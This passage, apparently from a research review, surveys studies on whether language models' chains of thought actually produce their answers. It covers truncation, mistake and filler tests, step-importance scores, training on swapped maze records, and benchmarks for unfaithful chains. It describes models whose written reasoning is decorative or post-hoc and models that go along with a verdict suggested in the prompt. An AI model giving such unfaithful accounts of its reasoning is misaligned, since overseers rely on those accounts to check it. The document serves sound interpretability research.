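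Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations (its internal numerical states) as input. They trained the probes to distinguish the steps that remained at the end from those the internal measurement had excluded at the outset. The probes were right 80% to 84% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Because the internal measurement had also shaped the labels, this result risked being circular, so the team repeated the training with labels from the random-order removals. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 83%.

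Gemini reached at most 60% on the same kind of classification, even though it could read the whole chain. The comparison with the probes is less fair than it looks, because they had learned from many labelled steps and Gemini had seen none. Gemini was also asked to judge whether later sentences would remain "logically supported" without the step, while the labels record whether the model still reached the right answer. Gemini was therefore judging coherence, and its judgments poorly predicted which steps the model needed.

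Nikankin and colleagues conclude that activations contain information about importance that the text alone does not reveal. But when they passed one model's chains through a second model, a probe trained on the second model's activations predicted the first model's important steps about as well as a probe on the first model's own activations. The second model had only the text, so the text must carry much of the signal, in a form that Gemini did not extract and that simpler text classifiers extracted only partly.

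This is the best available support for the defender's reply, but it has three limits. The labels still had to come from the first model, by repeatedly removing steps and having it answer again, so nobody has shown that a probe trained for one generator works on another without new labels. The labels also covered only the most and least important steps, not those in between. Most importantly, the problem set excluded cases the model could answer without a chain. The probes can therefore help find the important steps in a chain that the model needed, but they have not been tested on distinguishing a model that derives its answer from one that recalls it.

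Steps that look unimportant can be necessary, and the reverse also happens. "Let's compute vectors." counted as necessary in one chain, while the correct equation "13/9 = 52/36." could be removed from another. A step's length, position and amount of arithmetic were all weak predictors of whether it was necessary.

### Training on chains from the wrong problem

The examples so far have been coherent chains that a model may not have used. A training method can also make answers more accurate while producing chains that are useless as arguments.

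Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models' reasoning chains were records of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. Each entry gives a cell, the length of the path to it and an estimate of the remaining distance. A program can replay the record and check every entry against the rules of the algorithm, which is impossible with ordinary prose.

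Valmeekam and colleagues trained three models on 500,000 examples each. The first learned from mazes and their correct paths only. The second also learned to write the correct search record before the path. For the third, they shuffled the records between problems, so each maze came with a different maze's record but kept its own correct path. The table gives the share of mazes each model solved, first for the kind of maze used in training and then for mazes built in other ways.

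| Training examples contained | Same kind of maze | Kruskal mazes | Depth-first mazes | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct records and paths | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped records and paths | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The model trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct records and far better than the model trained on paths alone. In another pair of models, trained on a looser style of maze, the one trained on swapped records scored 89.1% and the one trained on correct records scored 56.2%. This advantage persisted when the team repeated the training with a different random seed.

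The swapped records would rightly score very low on a good measure of coherence, because they described the wrong maze. Accuracy still rose by 73 percentage points with them, so a low coherence score does not show that writing the records was useless. The same result shows that higher accuracy with chains than without them is not evidence that the chains' apparent meaning produced the answers.

These models are not examples of high causal fidelity, because the steps written in a search through another maze cannot explain a correct path through this one. The extra tokens may have given the network more room for computation, or training on them may have changed the network in some other useful way. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that such tokens work like additions to the prompt that make a correct answer more likely. They did not alter or remove a trained model's records to check whether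 its path depended on them.

Further training can also raise accuracy while lowering validity. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions, the model that had learned from correct records of looser mazes improved its accuracy on those mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The same training left validity high for the model in the table that had learned from correct records, so the decline is not inevitable.

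The benefit of swapped records may not extend to larger pre-trained models. When Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, it solved 99.7% of the standard mazes after training on paths alone, 100.0% with correct records and 98.0% with swapped ones. On depth-first mazes the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%, so correct records helped considerably and swapped ones did not. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with their main experiment. Fine-tuning with swapped records did raise the model's score on the standard mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%, but training on paths alone accounts for that improvement.

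### Correct answers with invalid chains

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) later found stronger evidence that the content of a chain can matter. It used artificial school mathematics problems for which a program has a record of every quantity and how each depends on the others. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of certain organs in each manatee, then asks for the total number of those organs. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16. A chain is valid if it parses, defines every quantity before using it, uses the right inputs at each step, has correct arithmetic and ends with the quantity requested.

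The experiment used models with 124 million parameters, trained on problems of up to 15 operations and tested on longer ones. Besides correct and swapped chains, it included chains with the opening sentences scrambled into a single unreadable block and the rest left intact.

| Chains used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
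| Scrambled, 10% setting | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Scrambled, 30% setting | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Swapped chains were slightly worse than no chains, the reverse of the maze result. The 81.7% comes mostly from short problems. On the longest ones, the model did little better than it would by always answering zero, which is right about 15% of the time. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout but not the size of the grid, whereas longer arithmetic problems require more calculations in sequence. A network can do only a limited number of these before it has to write down an intermediate result.

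The scrambled chains never passed the validity check either, but at 15 operations the 30% setting gave 74.9%, compared with 24.7% for no chain. A partly unreadable chain can therefore still help a great deal, as long as it is about the right problem.

Even the model trained only on correct chains sometimes wrote invalid ones and got the right answer. This became much more common as the problems grew longer:

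| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid chain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Valmeekam and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate maze experiment. Of the correct paths, 93.2% had a valid search record on the easiest mazes, compared with 51.8% on the hardest. Valid chains on familiar problems are therefore weak evidence that chains on harder problems are valid, even if the answers are still right.

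The details do not support reading the 31.6% as the share of answers that the model reached without its chain. Of the 750 invalid chains at 23 operations, 352 could not be parsed. In another 234, a step used the wrong inputs but still produced the right value. For instance, if there are 21 manatees and 21 salivary glands, a step can add the manatees instead of the glands and get the same total. In 119 more, a later step multiplied a wrong value by zero and so removed the error, which happens unusually often in arithmetic modulo 23.

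A model that made one of these substitutions may have followed its chain exactly. The step is invalid, but it produced the value that the next step needed. Other invalid chains may have had no effect on the answer. A validity score would penalize both kinds of chain without distinguishing them. Puduppully and colleagues did not change values in the chains and rerun the model, and they state that their experiments do not measure whether a chain faithfully records the computation behind the answer.

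Both projects relied mainly on small models trained from scratch on one kind of puzzle, with chains in a fixed notation. These conditions made exact checking possible but differ greatly from those of a large model trained on ordinary prose and code. The results establish that a model can reach correct answers through invalid steps even when all its training chains are correct, but the rates should not be applied to current commercial models. Accuracy at 23 operations differed by about ten percentage points even between two training runs of the same small arithmetic model on correct chains, although the share of correct answers with a valid chain was 68% in both.

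## Testing whether the model used its chain

To find out whether the generator used its chain, someone has to change the chain, run the generator again and compare the answers. Researchers have developed several methods for doing this since 2023, and each can miss some of the ways a generator uses its chain.

### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains for each question. The chains averaged four sentences.

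- **Truncation:** they cut the chain off after each sentence in turn, and also before the first one, and made the model answer at once.
- **Mistake:** another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error. The original model then continued the chain from there and answered.
- **Paraphrase:** a model that did not have the question reworded the beginning of the chain, and the original model continued from the new wording.
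- **Filler:** they replaced the whole chain with a string of dots.

The first two tests compare the model's answers before and after the change. The other two compare its accuracy.

| Test | What a change suggests | What no change suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The missing text mattered | The model did not need the rest of the chain |
| Mistake | The model used the altered step | The model ignored the mistake or corrected it |
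| Paraphrase | The exact wording carried hidden information | The wording was not what helped |
| Filler (compared with no chain) | Extra tokens help whatever their content | Extra tokens alone do not help |

Truncating the chain or inserting a mistake changed the answer far more often on some tasks than on others. The middle columns below give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where Lanham and colleagues made the cut or inserted the mistake.

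| Task | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| ARC, easy set (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

In one algebra question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the second figure in the chain was 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It followed the chain even though the question still contained the correct figure.

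The logic questions show why a gain in accuracy is a poor test of whether the model used its chain. The chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cutting it short changed about a quarter of the answers. The model was using its chains, but they led it to wrong answers almost as often as to right ones.

An unchanged answer after a mistake is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the mistake or noticed and corrected it. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases in their version of this test. Among the continuations that did not end in a wrong answer, the share that a language-model judge labelled as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. However, two people who labelled a sample of 500 continuations agreed in every case on whether the mistake had spread to the answer. Anyone running a mistake test should therefore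 report how often the answer became wrong, and treat any finer breakdown with caution.

Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, so Lanham and colleagues concluded that the chains' benefit did not come from information hidden in their wording. Filler dots gave no improvement over having no chain, but the dots were unfamiliar to the model, so this result does not rule out that a model could learn to use meaningless tokens. In the maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, records from the wrong maze greatly improved the accuracy of models that had practised writing such records during training.

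### Comparing answers with and without a chain

Running the full set of tests on many models takes a lot of computation, so Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by measuring only how often each gave the same answer with a chain as without one. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, models changed their answers less often when they were larger or the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that a less capable model may be the better choice when a faithful chain matters.

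Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found that comparing a model's answers with and without a chain can mislead, because a weak model may choose option A both times whatever the question. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model chose the same letter as before. They then divided the share of answers that matched with and without a chain by this rate.

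Accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected measure across the models and tasks tested, compared with 2.5% for the uncorrected measure. Part of this relationship probably comes from the formula, which divides how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain by how often it picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. Suppose an accurate model gives the same answer with and without a chain on 90% of four-option questions. The correct option keeps its letter in only a quarter of shuffles, so the model's corrected value is about 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6. A model that always chooses A gets 1 / 1 = 1. The accurate model therefore looks much less faithful, although neither value measures how the model used its chain.

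Bentham and colleagues found the same trend in the Llama 2 family, where larger models changed their answers less often. The trend may well be real, but a model that can answer a question without a chain may still use one when it has one. The comparison therefore measures whether the model needed a chain rather than what it did with the chain it wrote, which is what causal fidelity concerns.

### Scoring the effect of each step

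In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested single steps rather than whole chains. Their True Thinking Score (TTS) measures how much a step affects the probability of the answer the model gave after its full chain.

To calculate it, they cut the chain off after the step and add "The final result is", so that the model has to answer immediately. They then alter the step by adding a small random amount, between −3 and 3, to each of its numbers. If a sentence has no numbers, they delete it instead. They make the comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered as well:

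necessity effect = p(answer | earlier steps intact, original step) − p(answer | earlier steps intact, altered step)

sufficiency effect = p(answer | earlier steps altered, original step) − p(answer | earlier steps altered, altered step)

TTS = (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|) / 2

The absolute values mean that a step can score highly by pushing the model away from the answer as well as towards it.

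Suppose a model has to work out the total number of nails in five boxes of twelve plus seven loose nails. Its chain begins "5 × 12 = 60" and continues with the three steps below. The two invented figures for each step are the probabilities that the model answers 67, first with the original step and then with the altered one.

| Step | Earlier steps intact | Earlier steps altered | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
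| "60 + 7 = 67" | 0.98 and 0.40 | 0.90 and 0.30 | (0.58 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.59 |
| "So the job needs 67 nails" | 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.80 and 0.10 | (0.04 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.37 |
| "Check: 67 − 7 = 60" | 0.990 and 0.988 | 0.310 and 0.304 | (0.002 + 0.006) / 2 = 0.004 |

The middle row shows why Zhao and colleagues tested sufficiency as well as necessity. Changing the restated answer makes little difference while the addition above it is intact, so a necessity test alone would miss this step. When the addition is wrong, the model relies on the restated answer.

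On MATH, a collection of competition problems, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 had a TTS of 0.005 or less, so the two effects averaged at most half a percentage point. For Qwen3.6-35B the share was nearly 60%. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations. Others were checks, including one in which Nemotron3-Nano verified a trigonometric result. Altering the numbers in that check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a billion.

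In chains that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for harder competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. High-scoring steps appeared next to low-scoring ones, so a reader could not skip to the part that mattered.

Zhao and colleagues then removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from chains by Nemotron3-Super-120B and had the model answer again. The model kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps instead. This is stronger evidence than Zhai and colleagues' deletion of one step at a time, which can give misleading results when a chain repeats a step.

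They also trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 chains with half the steps removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%. The paper reports a 66% reduction in length, but the token counts it gives fell from 732 to 488, a reduction of one third.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that TTS detects a real difference in how models process steps. They found a direction that separated a model's internal states at high-scoring steps from those at low-scoring steps. They then pushed the model's states in that direction at an altered step the model had been ignoring. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this turned correct answers into wrong ones in 55.0% of cases, compared with 4.0% for a push in a random direction.

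TTS can still underrate a step whose only role is to prepare for later ones, because the model has to answer before it can write those later steps. This may partly explain why later steps tended to score higher. A step with a low TTS had little immediate effect on the answer, but it may still have affected the rest of the chain.

### Removing one sentence at a time

TTS requires the probability that a model assigns to its answer, which many commercial services do not provide. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used a simpler test that needs only the answers. They applied it to 16 models that were then at or near the frontier, for one or two dollars per model per task.

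For each chain, they removed one sentence at a time and asked the model to answer again. A step counted as necessary if the answer changed. They also gave the model each sentence without the others, and counted it as sufficient if the model recovered its original answer. Their overall score is

necessity × (1 − sufficiency),

where each term is a share of the steps. A chain in which a third of the steps are necessary and a sixth are sufficient scores 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28.

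The table gives results for six of the models, on judging whether short film reviews are positive or negative and on GSM8K's school arithmetic.

| Model | Reviews: necessary | Reviews: sufficient | Arithmetic: necessary | Arithmetic: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
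| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

The models that Basu and Chakraborty class as general-purpose, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, had necessity rates below 18%. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the rate was between 74% and 88% on five of six tasks and 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions.

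The full text of one review was "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about the flaw, the critical tone and the reviewer's dissatisfaction, and concluded that the review was negative. It gave the same answer when it was shown any one step alone and when any one step was removed, as one would expect from a model that could classify the review without writing out steps. MiniMax wrote nine steps about the same review, and removing the remark that "very, very" strengthens the sentiment changed its answer to "positive".

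Low necessity might simply reflect redundant reasoning, and Basu and Chakraborty's argument against this explanation does not work. They argue that if a model had *k* independent routes to its answer, removing one step could disrupt at most one of them, so necessity should be no more than 1/*k*. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would then imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for judging a short review. But two complete routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because removing any one step leaves the other route intact and the answer need not change.

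The necessity rate can be misleading by itself. On school arithmetic, Kimi-K2.5 answered 2% of questions correctly without a chain and 96% with one, yet only 1.4% of its steps were necessary. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding", in which writing a chain helps but no particular step matters. The chain may instead have been repetitive enough for the model to fill in any single missing step. Either way, Kimi needed to write something, but the deletion test could not identify what. The next section covers other cases in which deletion can mislead.

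The high figures for o4-mini need checking too. When it judged reviews, the prompt still contained the review, and even random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would have recovered the original answer about half of the time. The missing steps therefore cannot explain a sufficiency rate of 1.6%. One likely cause is that many replies contained no readable answer and the program counted them as changed, which would lower sufficiency and raise necessity. Such errors can be large. When Claude Opus sorted news stories by topic, the program first reported a necessity rate of 73%, which fell to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty corrected how it read the answers.

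They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps. Besides o4-mini, their main evidence is two DeepSeek models, but these are distilled models trained to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The low necessity rates for general-purpose models are less open to these doubts, since unreadable replies would have raised those rates.

### When a sufficient step is evidence of use

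Zhao and colleagues treat sufficiency as a sign that the model used a step, while Basu and Chakraborty treat it as a sign that the step is decorative. The two papers use the word for different measurements. Zhao and colleagues compare a step with an altered version. Basu and Chakraborty check only whether the model gives the same answer when it sees just the question and one step. The model may pass this check even if it ignores the step.

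The difference becomes clear if someone also tests the question alone. Here are invented probabilities of the answer 67 for two models that have written the same chain about boxes of nails:

| What the model receives | Model that needs help | Model that can do the sum unaided |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| The question and "So the job needs 67 nails" | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| The question and "So the job needs 65 nails" | 0.05 | 0.97 |

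Basu and Chakraborty's test would count the correct sentence as sufficient for both models. For the model that needs help, the sentence raises the answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.95, and altering it removes the benefit, so Zhao and colleagues' interpretation is right in this case. The other model answers 67 whatever the sentence says. The sentence appears sufficient only because the question is enough to produce the answer, so Basu and Chakraborty are right to consider the sentence decorative.

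Their score also penalises chains for stating a conclusion. A model may need every step of a long derivation to reach 67 and then write "So the job needs 67 nails". That last sentence is sufficient on its own, so it lowers the score, even though the model derived it from the other steps. It is reasonable to expect low sufficiency from intermediate steps, since a model that has to combine several of them should not be able to answer from only one.

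A large contrast between an original step and its altered version shows that the model used the words of the step, but not how it arrived at them. A model could recall the answer, write it in the chain and then copy it, and the step would get a high TTS. Distinguishing this from a real derivation requires controlling what the question contributes, which a later section addresses.

### Where the answer settles

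Truncation can also show when a model reaches its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains off after each sentence and measured the model's confidence in the answer it gave at that point. They tested three open models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions.

They excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without a chain, and kept only chains that raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, so their results cover only chains that helped. This makes early settling more surprising than it would be on easy questions.

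Confidence usually rose in one jump. In chains by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the largest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. Its position depended mainly on the model. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the chain, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43% to 68%. Both models kept writing after that point, often with sentences that expressed doubt or introduced a check.

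Before the boundary, the models sometimes became confident in a different answer and then dropped it. On one set of math problems, gpt-oss-20b's chains with such intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains that went straight to the final answer. This is good evidence that the early part of these chains helped determine the final answer.

Scalena and colleagues tested the boundary by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for difficult competition problems. The table shows the share of runs in which the model kept its original answer.

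| Numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer, but their figures support a weaker claim. Altering half of the later numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model was reading that text even if it did not need it. The comparison is also uneven, because they left the correct earlier part in place when they altered the later part, but removed everything after the boundary when they altered the earlier part.

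The first half of a chain can have high causal fidelity even if the answer settles early. If the nail model that derives its answer wrote its two steps and then added five sentences of checking, the answer would settle after the second step, and those two steps would still have produced it. Readers can use the point where the answer settles to decide which part of a chain to focus on. If it settles early, an expression of doubt near the end is poor evidence that the model might have changed its mind.

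### Measuring the text as well as its effect

Zhao, Basu, Scalena and their co-authors show that models wrote readable steps that had little effect on their answers. But none of the studies described so far in this section scored its chains for quality, so they do not show whether models are more or less likely to use a chain with a higher coherence score. A few other projects measured some property of the text alongside its effect, but none compared each chain's full coherence score with its measured use.

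In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of a step with people's opinion of it. They argue that editing a chain is a flawed test because a model can restore the missing information from memory. They therefore changed the model instead, training it further to make one particular step less likely, and then asked it the question again without a chain. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this training left 95.7% to 98.3% of answers to other questions from the same datasets unchanged, so it was fairly precise.

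Tutek and colleagues made models forget individual reasoning steps, and the steps that most affected the answer were often not ones that people found plausible. This is evidence against using human ratings of a step as a substitute for its measured effect, but that effect differs from causal fidelity. Suppose a model recalls its answer to a question about nails and writes "nails are metal" in its chain without using the sentence. Making the model forget that nails are metal might still change its answer. The test therefore measures whether a written step matches knowledge the model relies on, but leaves open whether the chain produced the answer.

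Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested the importance of each reasoning step without editing the text or the model. They had small Qwen3 models continue 50 times from each point in a chain and measured the share of continuations that ended in the original answer. A step's importance is the difference between the shares before and after it. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the share by more than ten percentage points.

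In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look much alike to a reader. The first, that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, had no effect. After the second, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the share of continuations that reached the model's final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

Only 1.8% of the steps in their main test set were consequential. Language-model judges that read the chains were very poor at finding them. Du and colleagues then trained scoring models on measured examples and had them pick the 0.5% of steps that they rated most important:

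| Final answer | Picked steps that were consequential | Best possible, given noise in the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | about 61% |
| Correct | 8–16% | 72% |

The scoring models may have done well on wrong answers partly because the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer, which made it easy to identify. For correct answers, the text contained far fewer clues. Du and colleagues asked about importance rather than quality, so a scoring model that failed this test could still be good at detecting invalid steps. But their result suggests that asking a scoring model directly which steps mattered does not solve the problem.

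Their measure can also miss steps that a model used. If the model that derives its answer about the nail would write "The nail is made of metal" in nearly every continuation anyway, adding that sentence changes nothing, so it would get an importance of zero even if the answer depended on it. Du and colleagues accept this because they wanted to know which steps changed the likely outcome.

The measure falls when a prompt makes a chain less important. On stories about everyday moral conflicts, 58% of one model's chains had at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested a verdict, the figure fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time.

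There is also evidence that clearer chains and greater use can go together. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tracked both during training in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They measured use by truncating the chain at each token and averaging how far the answer's probability was from its value after the full chain. To assess clarity, they removed the stated answer from the chain and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, with and without the question. The chain counted as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times. This resembles Wang and colleagues' condition that the question should add nothing once the chain is fixed, but it uses an outside model instead of the generator.

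Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. The model's use of its chain fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up very low, a model trained to answer without a chain scored about five percentage points higher on average. The chains on those tasks had become vague and had little effect on the answers, so their vagueness could have warned a reader not to rely on them.

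They then took eight tasks on which both measures were close to zero and showed the model 64 worked solutions from a stronger model before the same kind of training. By the end of training, the measure of use was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the worked solutions, and sufficiency was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Chains that scored better on both measures also tended to contain more concrete steps and calculations.

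Because these comparisons are mostly between tasks and training runs, they do not establish that, among chains for the same task, the more sufficient ones had more effect on their answers. But they are some evidence that a chain's quality and its use are sometimes related. When Yu and colleagues added either measure to the reward for correct answers, the other generally rose too, and accuracy stayed about the same.

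## Checking a fidelity test against known cases

Scoring a chain by altering it and rerunning the generator does not prove that the test measures causal fidelity. Different tests can also disagree about the same chain. Deciding which one to believe requires cases where the true reason for the answer is known from another source. Researchers have tried to get such cases by editing a model's knowledge, asking experts to label chains, and planting hints in prompts.

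Most of the results are AUROC values, which here give the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful chain is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rate faithful chains as more suspicious than unfaithful ones. With two classes, AUROC is a rescaled Somers' D, so an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a D of 0.5.

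Beating chance is a low standard. If unfaithful chains happen to be longer, any score that rises with length will beat chance, even if it measures nothing about the model's reasoning. So a fair check also compares the score with trivial predictors, such as the number of steps.

### Same answer, different reason

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create known cases by changing the facts a model relies on. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" matches the Berlin copy and misrepresents the London copy.

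A good faithfulness metric should give the matching explanation the higher score. Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does:

causal diagnosticity = pairs where score(matching) > score(mismatched) / all pairs

The design controls well for coherence, because both explanations are false statements of the same form. If someone tested each pair on both copies of the model, a text-only score would rank the same explanation higher both times. It would be right once and wrong once, so its diagnosticity could not exceed 0.5.

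Besides fact-checking, the benchmark has analogies, multi-step questions and counting problems. One counting problem asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stays two if an edit makes countertops fruit and grapes furniture.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The table covers the five that apply to reasoning chains. Four adapt the tests by Lanham and colleagues to record changes in the answer's probability. The fifth, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation.

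| Metric | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Range over four tasks and two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.286–0.752 |
| Filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.266–0.824 |
| Mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.405–0.599 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.509–0.609 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318–0.939 |

They conclude that no metric beat 0.50 across all tasks and models, which is true only if "beat" means a statistically significant difference. The paraphrase test scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations of task and model, but significantly so in only five. The filler test was the best metric on fact-checking with Qwen and the worst with Gemma, so a good result on one model is little reason to trust a metric on another.

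Some of the other low figures arise because the formula counts a tie as a failure, and a yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same result. When the truncation test recorded only whether the answer changed, its diagnosticity on fact-checking with Qwen was 0.030 instead of 0.752. Because of these ties, random guessing on a yes-or-no test would score below 0.50.

The edits did not always work either. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the matching explanation was more predictable for an edited model than the mismatched one. It was for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because those edits contradicted very familiar facts. CC-SHAP's lowest and highest scores both come from the analogies, so neither is good evidence about the metric.

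A more basic difficulty is that causal diagnosticity, like the unlearning test by Tutek and colleagues, concerns whether an explanation matches the model's knowledge. Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of the explanations to fit the edits and then gave them to the models. The Berlin copy could read "London is the capital of France" in its supplied chain and answer "no" because of that sentence. The benchmark would count the chain as unfaithful even though it produced the answer. A test that correctly detected when a model used its chain could therefore do badly on this benchmark.

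### Labels from people who read the chains

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *FaithCoT-Bench* to judge individual chains rather than a model's average behaviour. They collected chains from four models on 378 questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled more than 1,000 of the chains and judged more than 300 unfaithful.

The two expert annotators worked in three rounds. They first labelled every chain separately, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or had little confidence. Finally, they checked each other's labels and discarded any case they could not settle. Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa to correct for chance, was high, at 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject, partly because of the discussions and discarded cases. Even perfect agreement would show only that they applied the same standard.

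They were asked to read the question, the chain and the final answer, and to decide whether the chain reflected the model's internal reasoning. They had no information about that reasoning, so they looked for eight signs in the text. The most common were skipped steps, in 24% of cases, and explanations that focused on the chosen option and neglected the others, in 20%.

Many of these signs are flaws in coherence. If the model that derives its answer about the nail wrote "The nail is made of iron, so it conducts electricity", an annotator could mark the chain as unfaithful because it skips a step. The recalling model's tidy two-step chain would pass.

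In one real case, the model had to identify an ethnic group where people love dancing. It discussed all four options in its chain and chose one about the Irish, although the correct option was that no ethnic group consists entirely of people who love dancing. The annotators justified the label by writing "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". They may be right, but a reader cannot tell from the text whether the model had chosen the option before it started writing.

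Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the true reasoning, and they describe the signs as practical substitutes for it. They leave the question of whether the signs match what happens inside the model to future work. Until then, the labels are open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people cannot see whether an explanation is faithful. The labels are best treated as a careful record of which chains look suspicious to experts.

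### Comparing scores with trivial predictors

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) audited several kinds of score against these labels in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. Their main comparison uses 633 chains from the benchmark's two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Predictor of an "unfaithful" label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean entailment (how strongly the question and earlier steps entail each step) | 0.493 |
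| Number of steps without such support | 0.569 |
| Number of steps in the chain | 0.575 |
| Step-removal score, used as intended | 0.349 |
| Knowing that the answer is wrong | 0.696 |
| Prompted language-model judge | 0.771 |

The judge's AUROC was 0.782 on all 1,303 chains with complete labels.

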